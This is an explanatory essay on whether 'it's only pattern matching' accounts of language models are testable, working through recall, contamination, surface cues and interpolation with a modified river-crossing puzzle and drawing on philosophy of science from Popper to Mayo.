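# When "It's Only Pattern Matching" Can Explain Any Result: Testing Deflationary Accounts of Language Models

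## What "it's only pattern matching" says about a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such programs run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write software and have reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one of them solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that nobody in the research community denies these results. Researchers disagree about whether the models achieve them by reasoning or by matching patterns. On the pattern-matching view, the models have taken in so much text that something stored or learned from it supplies the answer, and no reasoning takes place.

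The pattern-matching view is a deflationary claim, meaning one that attributes a model's success to a lower process, such as recall or following a cue, and not to reasoning or understanding. But people use the label for at least five different claims. Four are testable and sometimes true, while the other is compatible with anything a model could do. Telling them apart takes a little knowledge of how the models are made.

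### How developers make a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its core is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might follow, written P(token<sub>i</sub> | token<sub>1</sub>, …, token<sub>i−1</sub>). After "To be or not to", a trained model gives "be" a high probability. To write a reply, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. The maximum number of tokens the network can read at once is its context length.

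Developers set the weights through training. They feed the network a passage with the next token hidden, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and use an algorithm called backpropagation to work out which weights to change and by how much. They repeat this across a training corpus that often runs to trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly.

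Developers make the base model useful through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good replies and on people's rankings of competing replies. Since 2024 they have also produced reasoning models, typically by rewarding a model for correct answers that a computer can check. These models write a long intermediate text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the philosophical disputes, Millière and Buckner (2026) stress that next-token prediction is therefore only part of how these models are trained. They call the inference that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else the "redescription fallacy".

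Few people outside the companies that build the leading models can inspect the training data. The claim that a problem "was probably in the training data" is therefore usually a guess that nobody in the discussion can check.

### Why recall counts as "lower"

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan argued that an animal's action should never be credited to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Psychologists still use this rule, known as Morgan's canon, though they disagree on whether it is a rule about simplicity or a guard against seeing human traits in animals.

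Learning by association ranks as low partly because it is so common. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that it appears in nearly all vertebrates and in honeybees and cuttlefish, so researchers often have independent grounds for thinking that a given animal can do it. Recall has a similar standing in language models, since everyone agrees that they reproduce some training text word for word, and a recalled answer needs no intermediate steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) builds the same ranking into its definitions. It defines memorization as near-exact reproduction of a token sequence, comprehension as learned association that survives paraphrase, and reasoning as a search through intermediate steps in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the search has found so far.

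### A river, a goat and a dove

An old puzzle shows how the five claims differ. A farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that can carry only one of them at a time, and must never leave the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings and is widely available online.

*GIM* (2026), a collection of test problems for AI models, contains an altered version of the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle. The traveller weighs 60 kg, the wolf and the goat 10 kg each, and the cabbage 1 kg, and the raft carries 70 kg. A new passenger, a 1 kg dove, gives 5 kg of lift to whoever holds it. The task is to find the fewest crossings. Holding the dove, the traveller can take the wolf and the cabbage together, because 60 + 10 + 1 + 1 − 5 = 67, and leave the goat alone. The traveller then returns with the dove and fetches the goat, which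 makes three crossings. A single crossing is impossible because the whole party weighs 77 kg even with the lift. The standard solution still gets everyone across, but it takes more than three crossings, so a model that repeats it gives the wrong answer. Four leading models from early 2026 averaged 0.796 on this problem, with partial credit.

Suppose a model answers "three" and gives the right plan. What is someone asserting who says that this is only pattern matching?

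### Recall and near-copies

The strongest version of the claim is that the training corpus contained this exact question with its answer, and the model reproduced it. Such views have historically been associated with the phrase "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. Millière and Buckner list that paper among the sources of the view that models rely on memorization and shallow pattern matching. But "stochastic" implies more than recall, since a parrot that draws its words by probability will also combine them in new ways. Verbatim recall can't explain everything models do, because they produce text that is absent from their training corpora and their capacity to memorize is limited. They therefore differ from the machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which converses by looking up every reply in a giant database.

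Verbatim recall can easily be the correct explanation of a particular answer. It would be ruled out if the model answered correctly and its training corpus lacked the question. Researchers have repeatedly documented contamination, the presence of test questions or their close relatives in the training corpus. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, examined Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. They found at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported results, word for word in one of the post-training datasets. The developers have since fixed the error. Mitchell's essay in the Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, describes an older case in which GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in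 2021 and much worse on later ones.

A weaker claim is that the model retrieves a similar example and makes small changes. Its best-known defender is Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. His 2024 paper *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* called language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, and by his estimate GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, was roughly a 3001-gram model. He used the term "approximate retrieval" because a language model rebuilds a likely completion word by word, rather than returning exactly what was stored, as a database does.

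He still uses the term for reasoning models. In his 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, he placed approximate retrieval "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this hypothesis, the chain of thought fills the context with text that makes a good completion easier to retrieve, much as a person might mumble to jog their memory, and does not record any reasoning. He thinks that the models mostly do not learn the algorithm behind a kind of problem, and that they improve because developers supply more examples and better rewards.

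If a model only retrieves stored solutions and makes small changes to them, it should do worse than usual on a problem whose nearest stored relative leads to the wrong answer. The dove puzzle is such a problem if its nearest relative is the farmer's puzzle with its seven crossings, but not if the corpus also contains a version in which the boat takes two passengers, because the answer to that version is three. So the claim has a factual part that a search of the corpus could settle. Kambhampati himself proposed another check, in which planning problems are altered to make retrieval less effective, to see whether the model can still solve them.

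Models sometimes behave just as he describes. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, with different answers. The models they tested were close to perfect on the originals, but on the variants OpenAI's o3 got 59.7% right and the older GPT-4o got 29.5%. In one variant, a condemned man must choose between a room of fires, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that have not eaten for three days. In the familiar riddle, the lions have gone unfed for so long that they are dead. A model chose the lions and explained that after three days they would probably have starved.

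Some errors in that collection are less clear. In another puzzle, three ants on a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the expected answer is that they cannot collide. Several models gave the standard probability of 3/4, but one of them first explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", as a person who took the sentence for a misprint would have done.

Near-copies are also much more common than exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the question, however different the wording. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the test problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. The best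 standard method for removing test questions from a corpus caught 6.5% of those duplicates.

### Surface cues

A surface cue is a superficial feature of a question that happens to correlate with the right answer. A model that relies on one needs no stored copy of the question. In a 2018 case described in The Yale Review essay, a network trained to spot malignant skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph showed a ruler. Doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one.

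Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has argued for this explanation more forcefully than most. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, written after a keynote lecture in December 2025, she lists contamination, approximate retrieval and exploitable "shortcuts" as separate reasons why a test score may overstate a model's ability. Her group's study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), used ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles each built around one simple idea such as "inside and outside". The solver sees a few grids before and after a transformation and has to apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked for the rule as well as the answer. When three reasoning models got the grid right, they also stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared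 with about 90% for people.

Some of the other rules were odd. The models received the colours as numbers, which the designers had meant to be arbitrary, but one of Gemini's rules depended on their size. These figures support a limited version of the cue claim. Stated rules are a kind of self-report, which Mitchell treats as a first approximation to the mechanism. In most of the solved puzzles, the model did state the intended idea.

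Her latest remarks to Quanta Magazine are milder than the label "sceptic" suggests. She said that reasoning models work, but that the text they write before answering may not reflect what goes on inside them, and that much of it can be cut. She wants models to reach the right answers for the right reasons because people could then trust them in areas where results are hard to check.

In the dove puzzle, the likely cue is the sentence about lift. Puzzle-setters rarely add a helpful object unless it matters, so a model might have learned to lower the usual answer whenever one appears. The cue claim predicts that such a model will fail when the cue stays but the correct answer changes. If the lift is half a kilogram instead of 5 kg, it is not enough for the traveller, the wolf and the cabbage, which together weigh 71 kg, so the answer goes back to seven, with the dove travelling beside the cabbage.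 A model that answers "three" to the original and "seven" to this version is not relying on the mere mention of lift.

### Interpolation

Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who grants that models handle new cases but says they do so only by interpolation. Interpolation means answering new cases that lie close to training examples under some stated measure of similarity, while extrapolation means answering cases far from any example. Unlike retrieval, interpolation doesn't require any single example to be near enough to adapt, because a thousand examples may each contribute a little. Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" covers both retrieval and interpolation. In an example from Nwadike and colleagues, a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type may have to reason its way through the fourth, but one that has seen ten thousand can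 do the next by something like "muscle memory".

The claim that a model is only pattern matching rules out reliable success far from the training examples, provided that someone has defined "far". For river puzzles it could mean the number of passengers, the number of altered rules, or the length of the shortest solution. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on a crossing puzzle about actors and their agents. Performance mostly collapsed from three pairs upward. The three-pair version, which takes 11 moves to solve, has the same number of passengers and the same solution length as the jealous-husbands puzzle, which textbooks have printed for centuries. By either of those measures, it is no distance from familiar examples. Commentators nonetheless took the collapse as a sign that the models fail on unfamiliar problems. To defend that reading, a sceptic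 would have to measure distance by the unfamiliar wording instead, which would lead to different predictions.

The larger versions of the Apple puzzle are even less informative. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three, so no reasoner could have passed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple findings reflected a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem.

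The contamination study provides better evidence for interpolation. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test built from short stories that require multi-step inference. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. Accuracy did not change on a related test of detective stories, but that comparison is weak because the model was already guessing there before the training. At the duplication rate the researchers estimate for real corpora, about 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. The model seems to have learned a skill that extends to questions similar to its training examples but no further.

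In the same experiments, training on the non-duplicate passages closest to the MuSR questions in topic and wording, as measured by an embedding model, barely changed the score. Training on material that could be solved in the same way did help. Interpolation between similar examples is plainly deflationary if "similar" means similar in words or subject. But if it means "solvable by the same procedure", a model that interpolates well has learned a procedure it can apply to new cases, which many people would call a modest form of reasoning.

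### Any learned regularity at all

The broadest claim is that a model's output reflects statistical regularities learned from data, which is true of every answer any language model has given. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) is the most careful recent statement of the pattern-matching view. It argues that the usual definitions of reasoning do not fit what these models compute.

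Let V be the vocabulary, L the context length and Δ(V) the set of all ways of spreading probability over the tokens in V. A language model with weights θ is then a function

κ<sub>θ</sub> : V<sup>≤L</sup> → Δ(V),

which takes any sequence of up to L tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. Mathematicians call such a function a Markov kernel. Because the next token depends only on the last L tokens and on nothing earlier, the model is a Markov chain of order L. What looks like reasoning corresponds, for Højer, to statistical regularities in this kernel, and no explicit logical mechanism lies behind it.

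Any device with a finite context fits the description "Markov kernel of order L". Consider a program that solves the dove puzzle by brute force. The traveller, the wolf, the goat, the cabbage and the dove can each be on either bank, so there are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 arrangements. The program reads the weights and rules from the text, discards the forbidden arrangements, searches the rest for the shortest route and prints it token by token. It never errs, and it recalculates if someone changes the lift. It is still a Markov kernel of order L, because it maps up to L tokens to probabilities for the next one (1 for one token and 0 for the others). The same is true of a theorem prover with a text interface, and of a logician who sees only a printed sheet with the last L tokens on it and must name the next word.

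A device fails the description only if its next token depends on something outside those L tokens, such as a clock or a notebook that it keeps between conversations. Such dependence is a matter of memory and has no bearing on whether the device reasons about the tokens it has. So no answer to the dove puzzle, right or wrong, could count against the kernel view.

Højer does offer something with more bite. He defines two measures of how logical a kernel is. Take a change t that preserves the logic of a text, such as calling the wolf a fox. The model is approximately invariant if its predictions before and after the change differ by no more than a small amount ε<sub>T</sub>, in symbols

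V<sub>T</sub>(κ<sub>θ</sub>(· | x), κ<sub>θ</sub>(· | t(x))) ≤ ε<sub>T</sub>,

where V<sub>T</sub> is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Likewise, if a rule of logic leads from x to y, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ<sub>r</sub>. Experimenters could estimate both numbers, and a sceptic who predicted that they would stay large would be taking a risk. But Højer adds that such measurements would only illustrate the stability of the kernel. On that view even a model with ε<sub>T</sub> and δ<sub>r</sub> at zero would not have shown that it reasons, and it is hard to see what performance would.

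Højer's reason is that training rewards a match with the data and does not enforce logical consistency. This is correct, and it is a good reason not to trust a model blindly, but it shows only that logical consistency isn't guaranteed. A given model may have acquired it anyway, and Højer's planned experiments, with small models trained on text whose logical structure he controls, could help to determine whether it has. His proposal that researchers say "inference" instead of "reasoning" is advice about vocabulary, and one can accept it without expecting the models to do anything differently. The phrase "pattern matching" need not be an insult. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) uses it admiringly to describe models that recover the meaning of sentences made largely of nonsense words.

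### How one claim turns into another

An argument over the dove puzzle might go like this. The model answers "three", and a sceptic says that it is only pattern matching, because the wolf, the goat and the cabbage appear all over the internet. An opponent replies that the answer on the internet is seven. The sceptic says there must have been a version with a bigger boat. The opponent searches the corpus and finds none, so the sceptic suggests that the sentence about lift revealed the answer. The opponent reduces the lift to half a kilogram, and the model answers "seven". The sceptic says that the training data contained thousands of puzzles about weights and boats, and that this one lies somewhere among them. The opponent then invents a puzzle with no river, unfamiliar rules and a solution forty steps long, and the model solves it. The sceptic replies that it is still a statistical model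 of text, and that "pattern matching" never meant more than that.

An honest, sensible person could make every one of these replies. But a single search could have refuted the sceptic's first claim, while no experiment could refute the last, even though the sceptic calls both "pattern matching". Neither the evidence for the first claim nor the conclusion drawn from it carries over to the last. The leaked ZebraLogic questions are excellent evidence that some models recalled answers to ZebraLogic, but they are no evidence that a Markov kernel cannot reason. If the model copied "three" from a web page, it did not work the answer out. We can't conclude the same from the fact that the model is a function from contexts to probabilities, because the brute-force solver is one too and it does work the answer out.

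Researchers have documented both contamination and surface cues. Recall, retrieval with small changes, cue-following and interpolation each explain some of what language models do, and a sceptic can reasonably explain one answer by recall and another by a cue. But it is fair to ask the sceptic which one explains a particular answer.

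## How a hypothesis can fit every result, and what that costs it

In the argument about the dove puzzle, the sceptic chose a mechanism only after seeing each answer. Philosophers of science call this accommodation, which means fitting a hypothesis to a known result. In a prediction, the hypothesis implies the result, and its author framed the hypothesis without using that result.

Whether a theory predicts a result or accommodates it depends on more than which came first. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the philosopher Elie Zahar's view that Einstein did not use the anomaly to construct the theory, so it supports relativity in the way a prediction would. Many people feel that a correct prediction is better evidence than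 a successful accommodation. Philosophers have argued over whether it is, and why, since William Whewell and John Stuart Mill disagreed about it in the 1840s.

### Theories that fit everything

In *Science*, a lecture about his own work, Karl Popper (1957) traced his interest in the problem to Vienna in 1919, when he was helping the psychologist Alfred Adler. Adler explained much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper once described to him a child's case that did not seem to fit this theory, and Adler explained it without difficulty, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience.

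Popper then imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men feel inferior, so the first needs to prove he dares to commit a crime and the second needs to prove he dares to attempt a rescue. Freud's theory explains the first man by repression and the second, just as easily, by sublimation. Admirers of these theories were impressed that they always fitted. Popper came to see this as their flaw, because a case is no evidence for a theory that would have fitted whatever the man did.

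He contrasted them with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly displaced. British astronomers looked for the displacement during the eclipse of 1919 and found it. If they had found none, that would have been strong evidence against the theory.

Popper made the idea more exact in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of his book on the logic of science. A theory is falsifiable if at least one possible observation report would contradict it, and he called all such reports its potential falsifiers. The claim that a model copied "three" from a web page has many, such as a report that a complete search of the corpus found no such page, but the claim that the model's output reflects learned regularities has none. Popper still thought some unfalsifiable ideas were valuable. He credited Freud and Adler with seeing some important things correctly,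 and thought these might one day belong to a testable psychology, but he denied that their clinical observations confirmed their theories.

### Why one bad result rarely settles the matter

A sceptic who predicts a drop in score and sees none doesn't necessarily have to give up the hypothesis. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, using Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with several assumptions about how matter attracts and repels these projectiles, the theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. François Arago took such a result to refute the projectile hypothesis, but Duhem pointed out that either that hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions was false, and the experiment could not show which. A physicist in this position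 has to infer the fault from its effects on the whole theory, much as a doctor diagnoses a patient from the symptoms.

Claims about language models are in the same position. "The model only recalls stored answers" implies a lower score on a reworded test only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, which link a hypothesis to a particular result. Here, they include that the corpus lacked the reworded questions, that the old answers are wrong for the new questions, and that the researchers graded the replies correctly. If the score holds up, any of these assumptions could be false, so a sceptic can reasonably question them. People who credit models with reasoning do the same after a failure, sometimes with good reason, as when critics pointed out that the larger crossing puzzles in Apple's study had no solution.

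Duhem thought that logic could never determine when to stop making such repairs, so he left the decision to what he called good sense. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory for years with one correction after another, and gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem wrote that logic did not compel Biot to give it up, but that holding out any longer would have been unreasonable. However, good sense differs from person to person, and each side in a dispute tends to think it has more than the other.

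### When a repair is worth making

Popper proposed a stricter rule that an auxiliary assumption is acceptable only if it makes the whole theory more testable. Assumptions that merely protect a theory from a result are usually called ad hoc. Popper's example was the contraction hypothesis of George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz. Physicists had believed that light travels through a medium called the ether, but Michelson and Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through it. FitzGerald and Lorentz suggested that moving objects shrink by exactly the amount needed to hide the effect. Popper wrote that this hypothesis had no testable consequences of its own. He admitted in a later footnote that he had been wrong, but he still considered the hypothesis less testable than relativity and suggested that hypotheses can be more or less ad hoc.

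Gershman (2019), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that people can rationally hold on to a belief by changing their auxiliary assumptions. He contrasts the ether case with a rescue that succeeded. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. This assumption was also made to save a theory from an awkward fact, but it implied that a planet would be visible through a telescope in a certain part of the sky, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune there.

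Imre Lakatos (1970) defined this difference in *Science as Successful Prediction*. He considered a series of theories, each of which adds auxiliary assumptions to the last to deal with some anomaly. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some new, unexpected fact, and also empirically progressive if observation bears out some of those predictions. A series that fails either test is degenerating. Lakatos thus judged a theory by the history of its repairs, whereas Popper had mostly judged a theory at one moment.

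In a radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos said that all theories face anomalies, and that nobody refutes a theory without having a better one. He did not think it dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to improve it, as long as its record stayed public. The philosopher Deborah Mayo points out in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) that his standard has a gap, because he conceded that people can defend any core idea "progressively" by blaming suitable auxiliary hypotheses. A sceptic who correctly predicts a cue in one puzzle has learned something about that puzzle, but it doesn't follow that the same model solves all other puzzles by cues.

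### "It was in the training data" and "the question gave it away"

Sceptics about language models rely mostly on two auxiliary assumptions, one about the corpus and one about the question.

Suppose a model does as well on a reworded puzzle as on the original, and a sceptic replies that the training corpus also contained something like the reworded version. This assumption is legitimate if the sceptic says how similar a text has to be, so that someone can look for it. Spiesberger and colleagues' definition of a semantic duplicate is one such standard. The assumption should also predict something besides the score that prompted it. If a stored variant explains the success, a model trained on the same text without that variant should usually fail, and the original model should do worse on further rewordings that have no counterpart in the corpus.

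The assumption starts out more plausible for some questions than for others. Olmo 3's training data contains so many duplicates of programming-contest problems that a sceptic can reasonably suspect one before searching. A sceptic has much less reason to suspect a stored copy of a puzzle invented after the model's training ended.

The assumption that the training data contained a puzzle, or "something like it", becomes ad hoc when the only evidence for it is the correct answer it is supposed to explain. A typical sign is that the sceptic broadens "something like it" after every failed search, from the same puzzle to the same kind of puzzle to any text about boats. Sceptics cannot search training data that a company keeps secret, which makes the assumption harder to judge. But secrecy does not excuse them from drawing testable predictions from it. For example, the assumption suggests that models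 will score lower on questions published after their training data ends, as GPT-4 did on programming problems.

The assumption about the question is easier to check, because everyone can read the question. To be legitimate, it has to name the cue. For the skin-lesion network, the cue was a ruler in the photograph, so covering the ruler should make the network less likely to call a malignant lesion malignant, and placing a ruler beside a harmless mole should make it more likely to call the mole malignant. Likewise, if the sentence about lift gives away the answer to the dove puzzle, a model should still say "three" when the sentence stays but the lift is too small to help.

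"There must have been some cue" has no such consequences. It resembles what Popper called a purely existential statement, which asserts only that something of a certain kind exists. No single observation contradicts such a statement, because the thing could still exist elsewhere. Even a short question has no limit to the features that someone could call a cue, such as its length, its tone or the fact that someone asked it. If an experimenter removes one feature and the model still succeeds, the sceptic can point to another. The sceptic may be right, but the model's success is not evidence that a cue was there.

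### Why fitting the past is cheap

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain what can go wrong in accommodation, which means building a theory to fit data already in hand. Data usually contain some random error, so even a true theory will not fit them perfectly. A theory adjusted to fit the data too closely also fits the error, which will be different in the next set of data. Statisticians call this overfitting.

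Take ten points on a graph that lie roughly along a line. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height, and will miss most of the points by a little. A polynomial with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through all ten, provided that no two lie directly above one another, but it may swing wildly between them and give a poor forecast of the eleventh. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a family of curves M will predict new data:

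log Pr(Data | L(M)) − k

Here L(M) is the member of the family that fits the data best, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose the first term is −12 for the line and −7 for the polynomial. The polynomial fits better, but after subtracting k, which is 2 for the line and 10 for the polynomial, the scores are −14 and −17, so the line is the better choice.

Hitchcock and Sober apply this to two imaginary scientists, whose story the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Penny Predictor builds her theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all the data. If we know both theories and can calculate their Akaike scores, it doesn't matter which scientist made predictions. But if we don't know how they built their theories or how many parameters each theory has, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. Annie's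 good fit is much weaker evidence of this, because she might have achieved it by adding parameters.

Explanations of what language models do are mostly verbal, so nobody can count the parameters in these explanations exactly. Still, a sceptic who explains one puzzle by a stored source, the next by a cue and the third by a different cue has roughly one adjustable parameter for every result. Ten such explanations would have fitted any ten results. Without an exact count, we are in the position of someone who knows only the two scientists' records, so whether the sceptic has predicted anything becomes informative.

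### Severe tests

Mayo emphasizes the test rather than the theory. In her terms, a hypothesis passes a severe test if it would very probably have failed had it been false. Surprising predictions often meet this standard, which is why predictions seem impressive, but a hypothesis built from the data can meet it too. In one of Mayo's examples, a teacher calculates a class's average exam score from the students' scores. The result is bound to fit the scores, whatever they are, but a wrong average would not fit them, so the test is as severe as a test can be.

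Popper's favourite example needed a rescue of this kind. One set of photographs of the 1919 eclipse, taken at Sobral in Brazil, did not match Einstein's prediction. The astronomers set it aside, arguing that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo considers this legitimate because they had evidence about the mirror besides the unwelcome results. Robert Hudson has disputed the history, and Mayo has replied that the photographs were suspect enough to discard.

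A search of a training corpus can be severe in the same way. A sceptic might look for a source only because the model gave a surprisingly good answer, but if the exact question and its answer turn up, it makes no difference what prompted the search. Had the corpus lacked them, the search would not have found them. (Finding the text doesn't prove that the model used it, which takes a further test.)

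Hunting for cues is riskier. The statistician Leslie Kish described research that compared many aspects of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. It found several strong correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance. Similarly, if a researcher checks 100 irrelevant features of a test's questions, and each has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck, about five will look like cues. To find out whether any of them is real, the researcher has to change that feature in new questions and see whether the answers change too.

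The philosopher Marta Halina has applied severe testing to claims about animal minds, and the same approach suits machines. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Who's afraid of the null hypothesis?*, recommends experiments in which each possible result counts against some theory that people hold. Many experiments fall short because they reject only a "null hypothesis" that nobody believed. He compares them to an experiment showing that an anvil breaks more glass cups than a feather does. Asking a model a famous riddle in its original words is not much more informative, because we would expect the right answer whether the model recalls it or reasons it out.

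### An example with numbers

Researchers could reword a familiar test so that the old answers no longer work, then check whether a model's score drops. Under the strict recall hypothesis, the model only reproduces stored answers, and its training data is unlikely to contain the reworded test. Under the general ability hypothesis, the model can solve problems of this type however they are worded. Under the adjustable hypothesis, the model recalls answers but may or may not have seen something similar enough to the new version.

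| Result | Strict recall | Adjustable hypothesis | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drop in score | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Drop in score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Each column adds up to 1, because the score either drops or doesn't. So a sceptic who has a reply ready for both results still cannot give both a probability of 0.9.

We measure how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another by dividing its probability under the first by its probability under the second. If the score does not drop, the result favours general ability over the adjustable hypothesis by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. That is weak evidence, and a sceptic can reasonably dismiss it. But ten independent results of the same kind multiply to 1.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 357 to 1. Even someone who initially thought the adjustable hypothesis a hundred times more probable would favour general ability after eight such results,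 because 1.8<sup>8</sup> is about 110. None of these results refutes the adjustable hypothesis, but each makes it less probable because it gave the result a probability of only 0.5, compared with 0.9 under general ability.

Strict recall does much worse, with each result favouring general ability over it by 9 to 1. The sceptic therefore did better by hedging in this run of results. Had the score dropped, however, the result would have favoured strict recall by 9 to 1 over general ability and by 1.8 to 1 over the adjustable hypothesis. Ten independent drops would have favoured strict recall over the adjustable hypothesis by 357 to 1. A sceptic who hedges loses less if the score doesn't drop, but gives up this possible gain if it does.

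Mixed results can favor the adjustable hypothesis. If the score drops in two tests out of ten, general ability still leads it by about 4 to 1, but with three drops the adjustable hypothesis leads by about 2 to 1. If models recall some answers and work out others, a hypothesis that expects some of each may be the best of these three. It would still lose to one that correctly predicted which tests would produce a drop. If that hypothesis gave each actual result a probability of 0.9, it would gain on the adjustable one by a factor of 1.8 with every test, whether or not the score dropped.

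The multiplication also assumes that the tests are independent. Ten rewordings that all keep the same cue provide closer to one result's worth of evidence than ten.

### Does it matter when the explanation came?

A sceptic might object that an explanation is no worse for being proposed after the result is known. Mill thought that successful predictions served mainly to "impress the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". If a hypothesis implies a result, it does so regardless of when its author thought of it. *Predictivism* defends this view for normal cases, on the ground that support depends on logical relations between the evidence and the hypothesis.

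Colin Howson gave a simple case in which accommodation works well. An urn contains black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ticket a thousand times, putting it back after each draw. They get a black ticket 300 times and conclude that about 30% of the tickets are black. The conclusion comes entirely from the data, and the data support it very well.

The objection is correct about timing, and most defenders of prediction now accept a version of it. They hold that a successful prediction matters as a sign of something else. Patrick Maher imagined a person who watches 99 coin tosses, recites the irregular sequence and predicts that the next toss will be heads. A second person writes down all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. We would trust the second person about the last toss, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2<sup>99</sup>,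 so some reliable method is a far better explanation. Marc Lange changed the example so that heads and tails alternate. The person who only watched is then just as believable, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it.

Lange's variation helps a careful sceptic. Suppose someone notices, after the fact, that a model fails whenever the nearest duplicate in its corpus has a different answer, and succeeds otherwise. This single rule covers many results, like the pattern in the alternating coin tosses, and the past results support it even though they suggested it. A separate excuse for each puzzle is more like the irregular sequence, because knowing that nine excuses fit their puzzles gives us no idea what will happen with the tenth.

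John Worrall adds that accommodated evidence often supports a specific version of a theory only if there is already some other reason to believe the general theory. For example, physicists calculated the wavelength of sodium light from the bands of light and dark it produced in an experiment. The bands support the wave theory with that wavelength filled in, but only if there is already some other reason to believe that light is a wave. Similarly, a correct answer to a reworded puzzle may show that if the model was recalling, the corpus must have contained the reworded version, but the answer gives no reason to think that the model was recalling.

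The earlier example shows how adjusting a hypothesis after seeing the result puts it at a disadvantage. Suppose the adjustable hypothesis gives an even chance that the corpus contained the reworded test. The probability of "no drop" is 0.9 if it did and 0.1 if it didn't, which averages to 0.5, as in the table. After seeing no drop, the sceptic settles on the version in which the corpus contained the test. This version gives the result a probability of 0.9, as general ability does, so the result doesn't favour either. But this version started with only half the probability of the recall hypothesis, because the other half belonged to the version without the test. If recall and general ability started out equally probable, the sceptic's version is therefore behind by 2 to 1. With ten tests and an independent even chance for each, it is behind by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024 to 1.

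Searching the corpus can remove that handicap. If researchers find all ten reworded tests there, the sceptic no longer has to assume they were present, and the results no longer favour general ability over recall. If a thorough search finds none of them, the probability of "no drop" under the recall hypothesis falls to 0.1, and each of the ten results favours general ability over recall by 9 to 1.

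## The same problem in explanations of animal behaviour

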